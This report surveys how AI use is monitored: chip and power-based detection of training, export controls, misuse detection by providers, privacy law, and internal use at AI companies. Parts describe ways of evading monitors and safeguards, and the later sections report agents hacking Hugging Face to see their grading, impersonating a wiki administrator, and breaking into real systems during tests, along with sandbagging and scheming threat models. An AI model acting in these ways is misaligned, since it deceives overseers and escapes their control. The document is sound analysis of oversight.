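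Training a model on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as running the finished model on it. This is because, after running the calculation forwards, the chip also has to work backwards through the model to find out how to adjust the weights, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward step.

Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop card to data-centre hardware. Of these, 867 were training runs, and in almost half of those the researchers had disguised the training. Another 352 used finished AI models, and 185 did something else, such as scientific computing or video rendering. They then trained a classifier to separate training from everything else, and it was 98.2% accurate. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work.

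Even with that false-alarm rate, most of the monitor's alarms can be wrong when illegal training is rare. Suppose a regulator checks 10,000 jobs and 100 of them are undeclared training. The monitor would catch 99 of the 100 but also flag about 303 innocent jobs, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be right. A regulator could use these alarms to choose whom to question, but they are much too unreliable to justify a fine.

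Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on unfamiliar disguises by leaving one type out of its training at a time and then testing it on that type. Accuracy averaged 95.2% on disguises designed without inside knowledge, but fell to between 43% and 87% on those designed by people who had studied the previous version of the classifier from the inside. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training on several linked chips. This result is more relevant to frontier training, which always uses linked chips, though the largest machine in the experiment had only eight.

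A monitor like this works only if nobody falsifies its readings. A customer who rents chips from a cloud company doesn't control the hardware, so the company could use such a monitor fairly soon. A developer or government that owns the chips could feed the inspector false numbers. Rahman and Tajdari say such owners would need chips with protected counters, signed messages to the inspector, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

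Building protections like these into chips will be slow. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. O'Gara and colleagues say nobody has settled how to protect a chip against tampering by a state, or how to stop these mechanisms from leaking trade secrets.

### Metering the power

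A power meter on the cable into the building avoids much of this problem, because the inspector can own the meter. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) worked out how well such a meter might detect training. In April of that year, Ansari had noted that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

Training on many chips makes power use rise and fall in a regular cycle. All the chips calculate at once, which takes a lot of power, then exchange results, which takes less, and the cycle repeats about once a second. A data centre answering users' requests shows no steady cycle because the work arrives irregularly. The training cycle drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can track a drifting signal through noise.

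The researchers had no recordings from a real data centre, so they simulated the power use. In each simulation, one large job, either training a model or serving users, took 90% of the computing load while several small training jobs ran in the background. The researchers generated 200 five-minute recordings of each kind of large job and set the alarm so that 1% of the recordings of serving users would trigger it. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of it.

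The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. This requires only modest equipment, but a billing meter that records only hourly totals would not detect the rhythm.

With a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute window, a data centre doing only harmless work would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 windows. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows. For each one, they calculate p, roughly the share of harmless windows that look at least as much like training, and turn it into a factor of 1/(2√p). They multiply the factors together as the day goes on and raise the alarm when the product passes 1,000.

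An unremarkable window, with p at 0.5, multiplies the product by 0.71. A suspicious one, with p at 0.01, multiplies it by five. If the product starts at one, five suspicious windows in a row, or 25 minutes, are enough to set off the alarm. In theory, this keeps the false-alarm rate below 0.1% however long the inspector watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the alarm went off three times, a rate of 0.15%, which is close to the theoretical limit.

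The combined test caught 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day when the runs were hidden using the strongest method Kimpson and colleagues found. Most of the remaining 13% would have escaped however long the inspector watched. In a small experiment on real hardware, training an equally good model with this method took 93% more computing, though nobody knows whether the increase would be as large at frontier scale.

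These results are promising, but they all come from simulated buildings. The simulation of training uses published measurements, but the researchers constructed the simulation of serving users themselves and haven't compared it with a real facility. Other activity in real data centres also has a regular beat, including some bulk processing of requests and the chips' power management. The meter detects only the beat, so an alarm would have to lead to an inspection or at least a conversation.

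### Training spread over many sites

Most of these methods work best when the chips are in one place. Rahman's simulations suggest that training spread over many small sites could cross all the legal thresholds without any site being large enough to require registration.

There are good reasons to doubt how far dispersed training would go in practice. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the European threshold. Rahman estimated the efficiency lost in a dispersed run from much smaller models than those in the simulations, and says the exact figures become very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. The estimated hardware cost rises from tens of millions of dollars at the European threshold to billions at the Californian one. Even then, a dispersed run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model no better than an ordinary run could with about a fifth of the computing.

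Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead because any technique that improves dispersed training also lets a company with huge data centres connect several of them. Some companies already train across more than one site because no single place can supply enough electricity. Kryś and colleagues distinguish this from decentralised training, in which volunteers pool their chips and nobody is in charge. Models from such projects have so far performed worse than others of the same size. If they improve, regulators may have nobody to contact about them.

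The doubts are strongest for frontier models, which matter most for loss of control and races between states. The doubts are weaker at the European threshold, where a training run costs tens of millions of dollars, which many companies can afford.

Rahman's proposed remedies rely less on sensors and more on people and paperwork:

- A chip registry with location checks. Dispersed training wastes computing, so it needs more chips in total, and a registry has more to find. Rahman rates this as highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states.
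- Rewards for whistleblowers. Many sites need many staff, any of whom might talk. The model is an American programme for financial fraud that pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty, and the US Senate has passed a bill to do the same for illegal chip exports. Rahman expects this to work well against private groups and badly against states, whose employees are harder to reach and protect.
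- Inspections at short notice, like those that the United States and Russia began at each other's nuclear sites in 2011. Rahman rates these as moderately effective against both, partly because one discovered site can contain evidence about the rest.

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and nobody has tried the measures against a real attempt. Whistleblowing and inspections do have the advantage of working with the chips people already own. Ordinary financial investigation would help too, since a private buyer can't easily spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI hardware without leaving records.

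All of them need time to work, and they get less of it when AI is progressing quickly. Very long runs are then not worth starting, because somebody who starts later with better chips will finish with a better model. Rahman calculates the longest run worth starting as T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I), where the terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware, software and spending, expressed as natural logarithms. At recent rates (1.37, 3 and 3.5 times a year), the sum is about 2.67, so T is about four and a half months. If a treaty cut growth to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, T would be about two years. A treaty that slowed AI down would therefore make longer projects more attractive to cheats, which would give inspectors and informants more time to expose them.

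### Limiting who gets the chips

Export controls apply before a run begins. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a ban on shipping a chip does little if the customer can rent the same chip in another country over the internet. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting round the restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls (BIS, 2026).

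Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains how the rule works. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Because buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand might pass advanced chips on, the rule also requires licences for shipping them to those countries, with an exception for American companies.

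"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Linked data centres are counted together. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40% of full speed, that many chips would take just over a year to reach the European threshold and more than ten years to reach the Californian one, so the limit is low enough to rule out frontier training.

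The rule limits training and also makes it easier to see. Morrison Foerster advises data centres, cloud companies and chip designers to review their checks on customers, and every licence application gives the government some information about who is using the chips. The same rule formally removed an earlier export category for model weights, leaving a control on chips, which are physical goods that customs officers can find.

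Ansari is more cautious about export controls in general. The controls depend on somebody being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, but they provide no means of doing so. They also depend on a few allied countries making nearly all the best chips, which may not last. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if governments could reliably monitor what chips are doing, they might have less need to stop other countries from buying them, although they would have to be extremely confident before lifting any existing ban.

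### What a visible run leaves unknown

Even if all of this works and a government knows that a company has just finished a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, it still doesn't know what the model can do. FLOP measure the computation used in training, and developers keep getting more capability from the same amount. Rahman cites an estimate that algorithms for the main phase of training become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need about 3.3 × 10^24 next year and 1.1 × 10^24 the year after, well below the European threshold.

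Some strong models already fall below these thresholds. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model, took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a third of the European threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. The compute used to train frontier models has also doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. Ansari mentions a proposal to raise the European threshold to 10^26, which would exclude many of those models but also miss more of the strong ones.

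A threshold makes more sense as a reason to look closer than as a measure of danger. Under the EU's rules, crossing it requires the developer to test the model, and the AI Office can demand access and run its own evaluation. Those tests can find abilities that monitoring power use would not reveal. But the developer must first report the run, or somebody else must discover it, and the office has few people to carry out the tests.

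Observers can't tell from a training run how anyone will use the model. The developer may use it internally before outsiders know it exists, offer it to customers, or publish the weights. Observers would have to see customers' requests to know whether they are asking for help with homework or with a virus, because the chips draw power in either case.

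## Use through a provider's servers

A company that runs a model for its customers can read their requests, which nobody can learn from a chip's power use. When someone asks a chatbot for help growing a virus, the provider has both the request and the answer. It usually also has the person's email address, a payment method and the IP address the request came from. The provider can also review weeks of messages, and the pattern across them often reveals more than any single message.

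Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, uses this information. Leads come from automated tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators work out what the user was doing and, where they can, who the user is. They ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the company's safeguards.

### What a provider can do

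A provider can respond to suspected misuse in several ways, some of which hurt an innocent user much more than others do when the suspicion is wrong.

| Response | What happens | What a mistake costs a harmless user |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to help | An unanswered question |
| Classifier | A separate, smaller AI system stops the answer | An unanswered question, or an answer from a weaker model |
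| Limits | The provider caps use or withholds some abilities | Worse service |
| Identity check | Users must show who they are or where they work | Paperwork, less privacy, and exclusion for anyone without the right papers |
| Ban | The provider closes the account | A tool they may need for work |
| Report to the police | The provider passes on the user's name and messages | Questioning, or worse |

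Refusal is the simplest response. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister, which it refused to do. The same user also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, and OpenAI concluded from those reports that the effort was large and sustained.

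Classifiers are a second check in case the model doesn't refuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. With this safety margin, fewer dangerous requests get through, and someone who finds a small gap in the classifier usually reaches only harmless material. Many users complained when Anthropic made the margin much larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The company did so because the underlying model is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

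### What providers have caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket and, after the test apparently failed, returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic could watch the group develop its software, whereas outside investigators usually have to reconstruct weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. The company banned the accounts and shared what it knew with public and private partners, but the group had already built simulation tools that didn't need Claude.

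Users can also reveal their plans by using a chatbot for office work. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how operators used accounts, probably run from China, to write social media posts posing as ordinary Americans worried about electricity prices. The operators had also asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that described their aims and how they hoped to avoid detection. OpenAI banned the accounts and found little sign that real people had engaged with the posts.

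Providers get some leads from outside sources. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a tip from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

These cases show that monitoring can find serious misuse, but in several of them detection came too late to prevent harm. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had already stolen more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body, along with mail from at least eight organisations. In another case, criminals stole a software company's data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. A human review that takes a day can't stop an attack that fast, although it can prevent the next one.

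These reports describe only the misuse that the providers found, so they can't be used to work out what share of misuse the providers catch. Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but it included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, and nobody knows how many attackers escaped notice.

There is better evidence that strong safeguards push people towards weaker models. The only misuse in Anthropic's September report that involved Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5 was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. A researcher planning risky work on bird flu could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers on the others blocked the subject. Staff at the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up on extracting Fable's hacking skills and turned to models whose safeguards they thought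 were weaker. Pushing people towards other models reduces the harm only while those models are much less capable, and that may not last long.

### A false-alarm example

Suppose, for illustration, that a service has 1.2 billion users and that 120 of them, or one in ten million, want to use it to do serious harm. A monitor that detects 99% of malicious users and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would catch about 119 of the 120, but it would also flag about 1.2 million harmless people. Only about one in 10,000 flagged users would be malicious.

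This monitor raises false alarms at about a thirtieth the rate of the chip-telemetry classifier that Rahman and Tajdari tested, but its flags are much less reliable because malicious users are so rare. For half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless user in ten million.

Providers can reduce the problem by reviewing flags in stages. For example, a slower automated check might examine everyone the monitor flags and keep 95% of the malicious users and 1% of the harmless ones. Trained staff might then review the remaining users and keep 90% of the malicious ones and 1% of the harmless ones.

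| After this stage | Malicious users still flagged | Harmless users still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor on every user | 119 | 1,200,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Second automated check | 113 | 12,000 | 1 in 107 |
| Human review | 102 | 120 | 46% |

Staff now read the messages of about 12,000 harmless people instead of 1.2 million, but 18 of the 120 malicious users go undetected, compared with one or two before. The calculation also assumes that each stage makes different mistakes, but if the first stage wrongly flags a crime novelist's questions, the second may well flag them too.

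A narrower target also helps. Suppose the provider looks only for dangerous biology, a subject that one user in a thousand raises, including 40 of the 120 malicious users. The original monitor now examines 1.2 million people. It catches nearly all of the 40 and wrongly flags about 1,200 others, so about one flag in 31 is correct before any further review. The provider would need other monitors to catch the remaining 80 malicious users.

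Narrowing what a classifier blocks takes work. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier to avoid holding back the whole model, then spent several weeks rewriting the rules to allow more harmless questions.

How many false alarms a provider can accept depends on what it does with them. 1.2 million may be tolerable if each one only blocks an answer, but even the 120 left after human review are a serious problem if each leads to a police visit. OpenAI's responses roughly follow this order, from mild to severe. Most cases, including bans for violence, stay between the company and the user. OpenAI investigates a limited subset more deeply and notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people.

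### Where monitoring is blind

Reviewing in stages works only if the conversation contains evidence of harm. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may ask the same question about a virus. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that a filter that judges only the text will therefore refuse some legitimate requests and allow some dangerous ones, however strict it is. The filter can consider the user's stated purpose, but the user may be lying about it.

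Anthropic met this problem with two researchers who were using Claude to study venoms and toxins. Their work had stated medical aims, but it could also have produced harmful substances. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of the work through by design, since it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic doesn't claim that either researcher meant any harm. Some scientists may not know what their work is for, and a monitor can't detect a harmful intention they don't have. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of people on biological weapons, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

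Sometimes the harm is visible only across many conversations. A Chinese company used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. At least 25,000 people talked to these personas in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and no single one showed the deception or how the company made money from it.

Providers have more trouble looking across conversations when a user divides the work between accounts or companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different AI models for different parts of an operation. The dating company did this, and no single provider could see the whole operation until Anthropic shared its findings with the others. Sharing helps after somebody has noticed a problem, but it's less useful if every part looks harmless to the company that sees it.

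Resold access hides users behind the reseller's account. In one of Anthropic's cases, an account that looked like a single customer's belonged to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated people. One of them used Claude to draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and finished in about an hour. A provider that looks for patterns in such an account sees different people's work mixed together.

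Some providers offer business customers a service that keeps no record of their messages. A classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but nobody can search past messages for a pattern. Anthropic found that virologists in countries it doesn't serve were reaching Claude through such a service. It now requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that this requirement has real downsides with customers.

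A provider might one day be unable to read messages even as they arrive. de Mello Barreto (2025) notes in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* that some companies are working on ways for a model to compute on encrypted data. If they succeed, hosted use would be about as hard to observe as local use, although the provider could still close a user's account.

But closing accounts often doesn't work for long. The operator of the virologists' platform returned within days of Anthropic's bans in May 2026. The problem is larger with distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to a fourth, Alibaba.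 When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic soon moved to another.

Distillation can also move a threat from one class to another. The distilled model gains some of the original's abilities without the original's safeguards, and if its developer publishes the weights, people can use those abilities where no provider is monitoring.

### The June 2026 export directive

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. It also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of the researchers' report.

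At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

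Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. It reported that weaker models, including one from a Chinese company, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested Fable's safeguards, before and after the changes that followed, and agreed that they were extremely strong.

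On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5, but it left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more ordinary programming work. The department lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

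*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also never treated remote access as an export, and its published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 indicated that remote access was not one. Congress was considering a bill to give the department the power to control remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

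However the courts rule, the case shows that a provider can see how its model is used without knowing who is using it. Anthropic could examine what people asked Fable 5 to do, but it couldn't determine their citizenship from those requests. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but not whether a person in the United States is a foreign citizen.

Business customers make this harder, because a request may come from a company's software and the provider may not know which employee made it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm's guide, advises companies to work out which of their foreign staff could reach such models, even indirectly through internal tools. No provider can work that out from its own records. To comply at once, Anthropic had to treat every user as a foreign national, so the false-alarm rate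 among Americans was 100%.

### Checking who the user is

Identity checks are more practical if they cover only users who want dangerous capabilities. Wybitul proposes requiring no check for everyday questions and ordinary programming, but a work email address and confirmation from the user's institution for advanced biological engineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity. A classifier would detect when an answer began to involve one of these advanced subjects, and the system would stop unless the user had the right credentials.

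With such a system, a virologist could get better help than now, since the provider would no longer have to refuse everyone in order to refuse an attacker. A malicious user without credentials couldn't get round the restriction by asking innocent-looking questions, because the subject itself would trigger the check. After its toxin cases, Anthropic similarly concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities was through programmes for trusted users.

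The system would also burden people who have done nothing wrong. Wybitul accepts that it would reduce privacy, distribute access unequally and inconvenience people whom the classifier flags by mistake. An independent researcher or a scientist at a little-known university may struggle to find someone the provider trusts to vouch for them.

A credential is also less informative than it seems. The scientists in Anthropic's biology cases appear to have been real researchers, several of them on state-supported projects. Checking their employment might have confirmed what they said about themselves, but someone would still have had to decide whether to trust their institutions. AI companies have little experience judging governments and laboratories. Even so, knowing the institution gives them something to judge, which they lack when the customer is an anonymous account with a borrowed card.

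### Privacy and the duty to report

This monitoring means a company may read what people tell a chatbot in confidence. In the United States, the main constitutional protection is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government. De Mello Barreto explains how courts might apply it to AI.

Since *Katz v. United States* in 1967, government surveillance has counted as a search if it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy. In *United States v. Miller* in 1976 and *Smith v. Maryland* in 1979, the Supreme Court held that people generally have no such expectation for information they voluntarily give to someone else, such as a bank. On that reasoning, the government could obtain chatbot conversations fairly easily, because users voluntarily give them to a company.

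More recent decisions favour privacy. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), an appeals court gave emails stronger protection than business records, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court protected mobile phone location records. Since *Carpenter*, courts have tended to consider how revealing the data is, how much it covers, and whether its collection is automatic and hard to avoid. Chatbot conversations can be extremely revealing, and they cover more of people's lives every year. Users' weakest argument is that the collection is automatic and hard to avoid, since they choose what to type, but this argument will become stronger if people can't do their jobs without AI.

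The Fourth Amendment doesn't stop a company from looking at its customers' messages. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act, a federal law, does restrict this, but it makes exceptions, for example when users consent. It also lets a provider alert the authorities if it reasonably believes somebody is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. De Mello Barreto found that, as of March 2025, AI companies had legal ways to report a threat but no clear duty to do so.

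One American precedent for a reporting duty is the law on child sexual abuse material. Online services must report any they find to a national clearing house, but they don't have to search for it. Appeals courts have accepted this because the company, not the government, decides whether to search. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports between January and June 2026, so a reporting duty can work on a large scale. But this material is easier for reviewers to judge than threats of violence, because it is illegal regardless of who has it or what they intended.

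A company that only has to report what it finds has a reason not to look. De Mello Barreto compares this with the situation at Meta, which reports abuse images from public Facebook pages but can't detect them on WhatsApp, where it encrypts messages by default.

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 goes further. It makes banks keep records of their customers and report transactions above set amounts. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records. An AI version could require providers to keep certain logs, but a conversation has no equivalent of a dollar amount above which it becomes suspicious. Because conversations are also more intimate than bank records, de Mello Barreto suggests extra protections:

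- Automated systems would scan only for defined catastrophic threats, such as attempts to build biological weapons.
- Providers would not send the government conversations that nobody had flagged, and would delete stored data after a fixed period unless a warrant required them to keep it.
- Police could not use the data to pursue other offences.
- An independent board would review the monitoring, and users could sue over improper access.

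Supporters of confidential AI use have a strong reply to both models. People ask chatbots about things they would not tell a doctor or a spouse, and some will stop if they think a stranger may read the conversation. Somebody with violent thoughts might lose a source of help as a result. Monitoring may deter that person more than somebody planning violence, who can switch to a downloaded model. When OpenAI disclosed that human reviewers could pass threats on to the police, many users were furious, as Al-Sibai reported in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*.

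Governments also request stored conversations. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 309 requests in the second half of 2025, of which 209 led to a disclosure. The company lists 794 for the first half of 2026, more than two and a half times as many, though still few for a service of ChatGPT's size. Keeping logs for longer helps investigators find misuse and also gives governments more data to request.

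The Tumbler Ridge shooting has put pressure on companies from the other direction. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account months before the shooting, and about a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police but decided against it. The monitor had flagged her and employees had reviewed her account, so a more sensitive monitor would have made no difference. The decision depended on how much evidence the company required before calling the police.

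British Columbia has since sued OpenAI in California, and its attorney general says the company refused to give the province the attacker's chat history, as Weichel reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. The bill would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (The Canadian Press, 2026). In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist argues for requiring companies to be more open about what they do rather than requiring them to report users to the police.

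A lower threshold would probably have led OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but it would also lead the company to report many more people who were never going to hurt anyone. In the illustrative example, if the provider reported everyone still flagged after the second automated check, without human review, the police would hear about 11 more malicious users and 11,880 more harmless ones.

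## AI used inside the organisation that built it

When a company uses its own model, it is both provider and user, so nobody outside handles the requests. For Kwon and Casper, internal use begins when a system starts doing real work. A model is in development while engineers are still building it, and in use once the company relies on it to write code or run experiments, even if no customer ever uses it.

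The most capable systems start out this way. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, predicted that some might stay inside for their whole working lives. AI researchers are the scarcest labour an AI company has, and a company that automates their work can pull further ahead of its rivals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of July 15, 2026, when the most capable was an unreleased system called Model 2, slightly stronger overall than Mythos 5. In a September post, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. (The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.)

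AI companies often run internal systems with fewer restrictions than the ones their customers use. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and systems that can read the company's code, start training runs and use other AI systems. An employee who asked a helpful-only model for help with growing a virus would probably get it. The employer could also identify the employee, which a chatbot company often can't do with its customers. The developer can therefore observe internal use better than anyone can observe any other class, but regulators and the public can see little more of it than of a model on someone's home computer.

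### What outsiders learn from a release

In January 2026 Kwon and Casper argued that the lack of outside signals from internal use, such as user reports and press coverage, creates a circular problem for enforcement. A regulator normally establishes that a law applies to a company before demanding documents, but here the documents contain the facts that decide whether the law applies, such as how much computing went into training. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, have inspectors on site who can see monitoring data as it comes in.

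METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows how much an evaluator can depend on evidence from outside the developer. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, was checking Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage, and part of its confidence came from the weeks the model had already spent in public use without a major incident. No such evidence existed for Model 2. Public use is also weaker evidence than it seems, because members of the public can't ask a model to start a training run on Anthropic's computers.

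Kwon and Casper go slightly too far in saying that internal use generates no outside signals, because agents sometimes reach outside systems. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. OpenAI agents also took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. On May 26 they began making some edits from an account whose name matched an administrator's, except that a nearly identical Cyrillic letter replaced one Latin letter. Moody (2026) writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this months before it became public in September. A wiki administrator who noticed the edits would have had little reason to suspect an AI company's test.

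### The threats inside a company

Stix and colleagues worry most about a scheming system, one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. If a company unknowingly used such a system for AI research, the system would get computing power, access to code and influence over later models as part of its job, without having to break in anywhere.

A model could also sabotage research subtly. Anthropic's report considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms a little across many tasks. For example, a model that tests its successor's safety might choose slightly uninformative tests, each of which would look like an ordinary mediocre experiment. Anthropic concludes that it would probably prevent sandbagging from causing catastrophic harm if the model's misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts.

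Unreleased models are also attractive to thieves, because they may be better than anything on sale. Kwon and Casper list protections such as computers with no internet connection, special hardware to guard the weights, and checks on staff and suppliers. These cost money and slow the work down, so a company racing its competitors has a reason to do less of them.

An employee with the right permissions could also redirect an internal system towards a harmful goal, either on purpose or through badly written instructions. On a larger scale, Stix and colleagues worry that automated research could let a company accumulate economic and political power before anyone outside notices. Good internal records may expose a rogue employee, but they are of little use against rogue managers, who control the records and can decide who reads them.

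### Records that nobody can interpret

Outsiders mostly lack records of how a developer uses AI internally, and even the developer, which has them, may be unable to tell what an AI system is aiming at. A disclosure law can help outsiders get the records, but it can't give a regulator an understanding that the developer doesn't have.

For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were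 not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan without being caught, its aims matter less, so an argument based on limited ability doesn't depend on knowing them. But each stronger model weakens that argument, and nothing in METR's review suggests that the evidence about aims is improving fast enough to replace it.

Anthropic acknowledges in its report that models may have stronger covert abilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular situations. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its test records will look the same as those of a model that behaves well everywhere.

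Developers can also damage their own evidence. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors check it for signs of bad intentions. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses lapses that the company disclosed. In one, this reasoning was often exposed to grading during training. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that looks good. The developer also doesn't always record everything, though it can. In another lapse, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources while nobody was monitoring them.

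Evaluators may remain uncertain even with more access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

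### The testing incidents of 2026

Some of the best public evidence about unreleased or unguarded models comes from tests that went wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. As is standard in such tests, they ran without the cyber safeguards used on released models.

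Anthropic had records of all four incidents, but its first search found only three. That search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet, and it disclosed the three incidents on July 30. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that the first search had missed. These contained the fourth incident, which took place in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and had gone unrecognised for about seven months.

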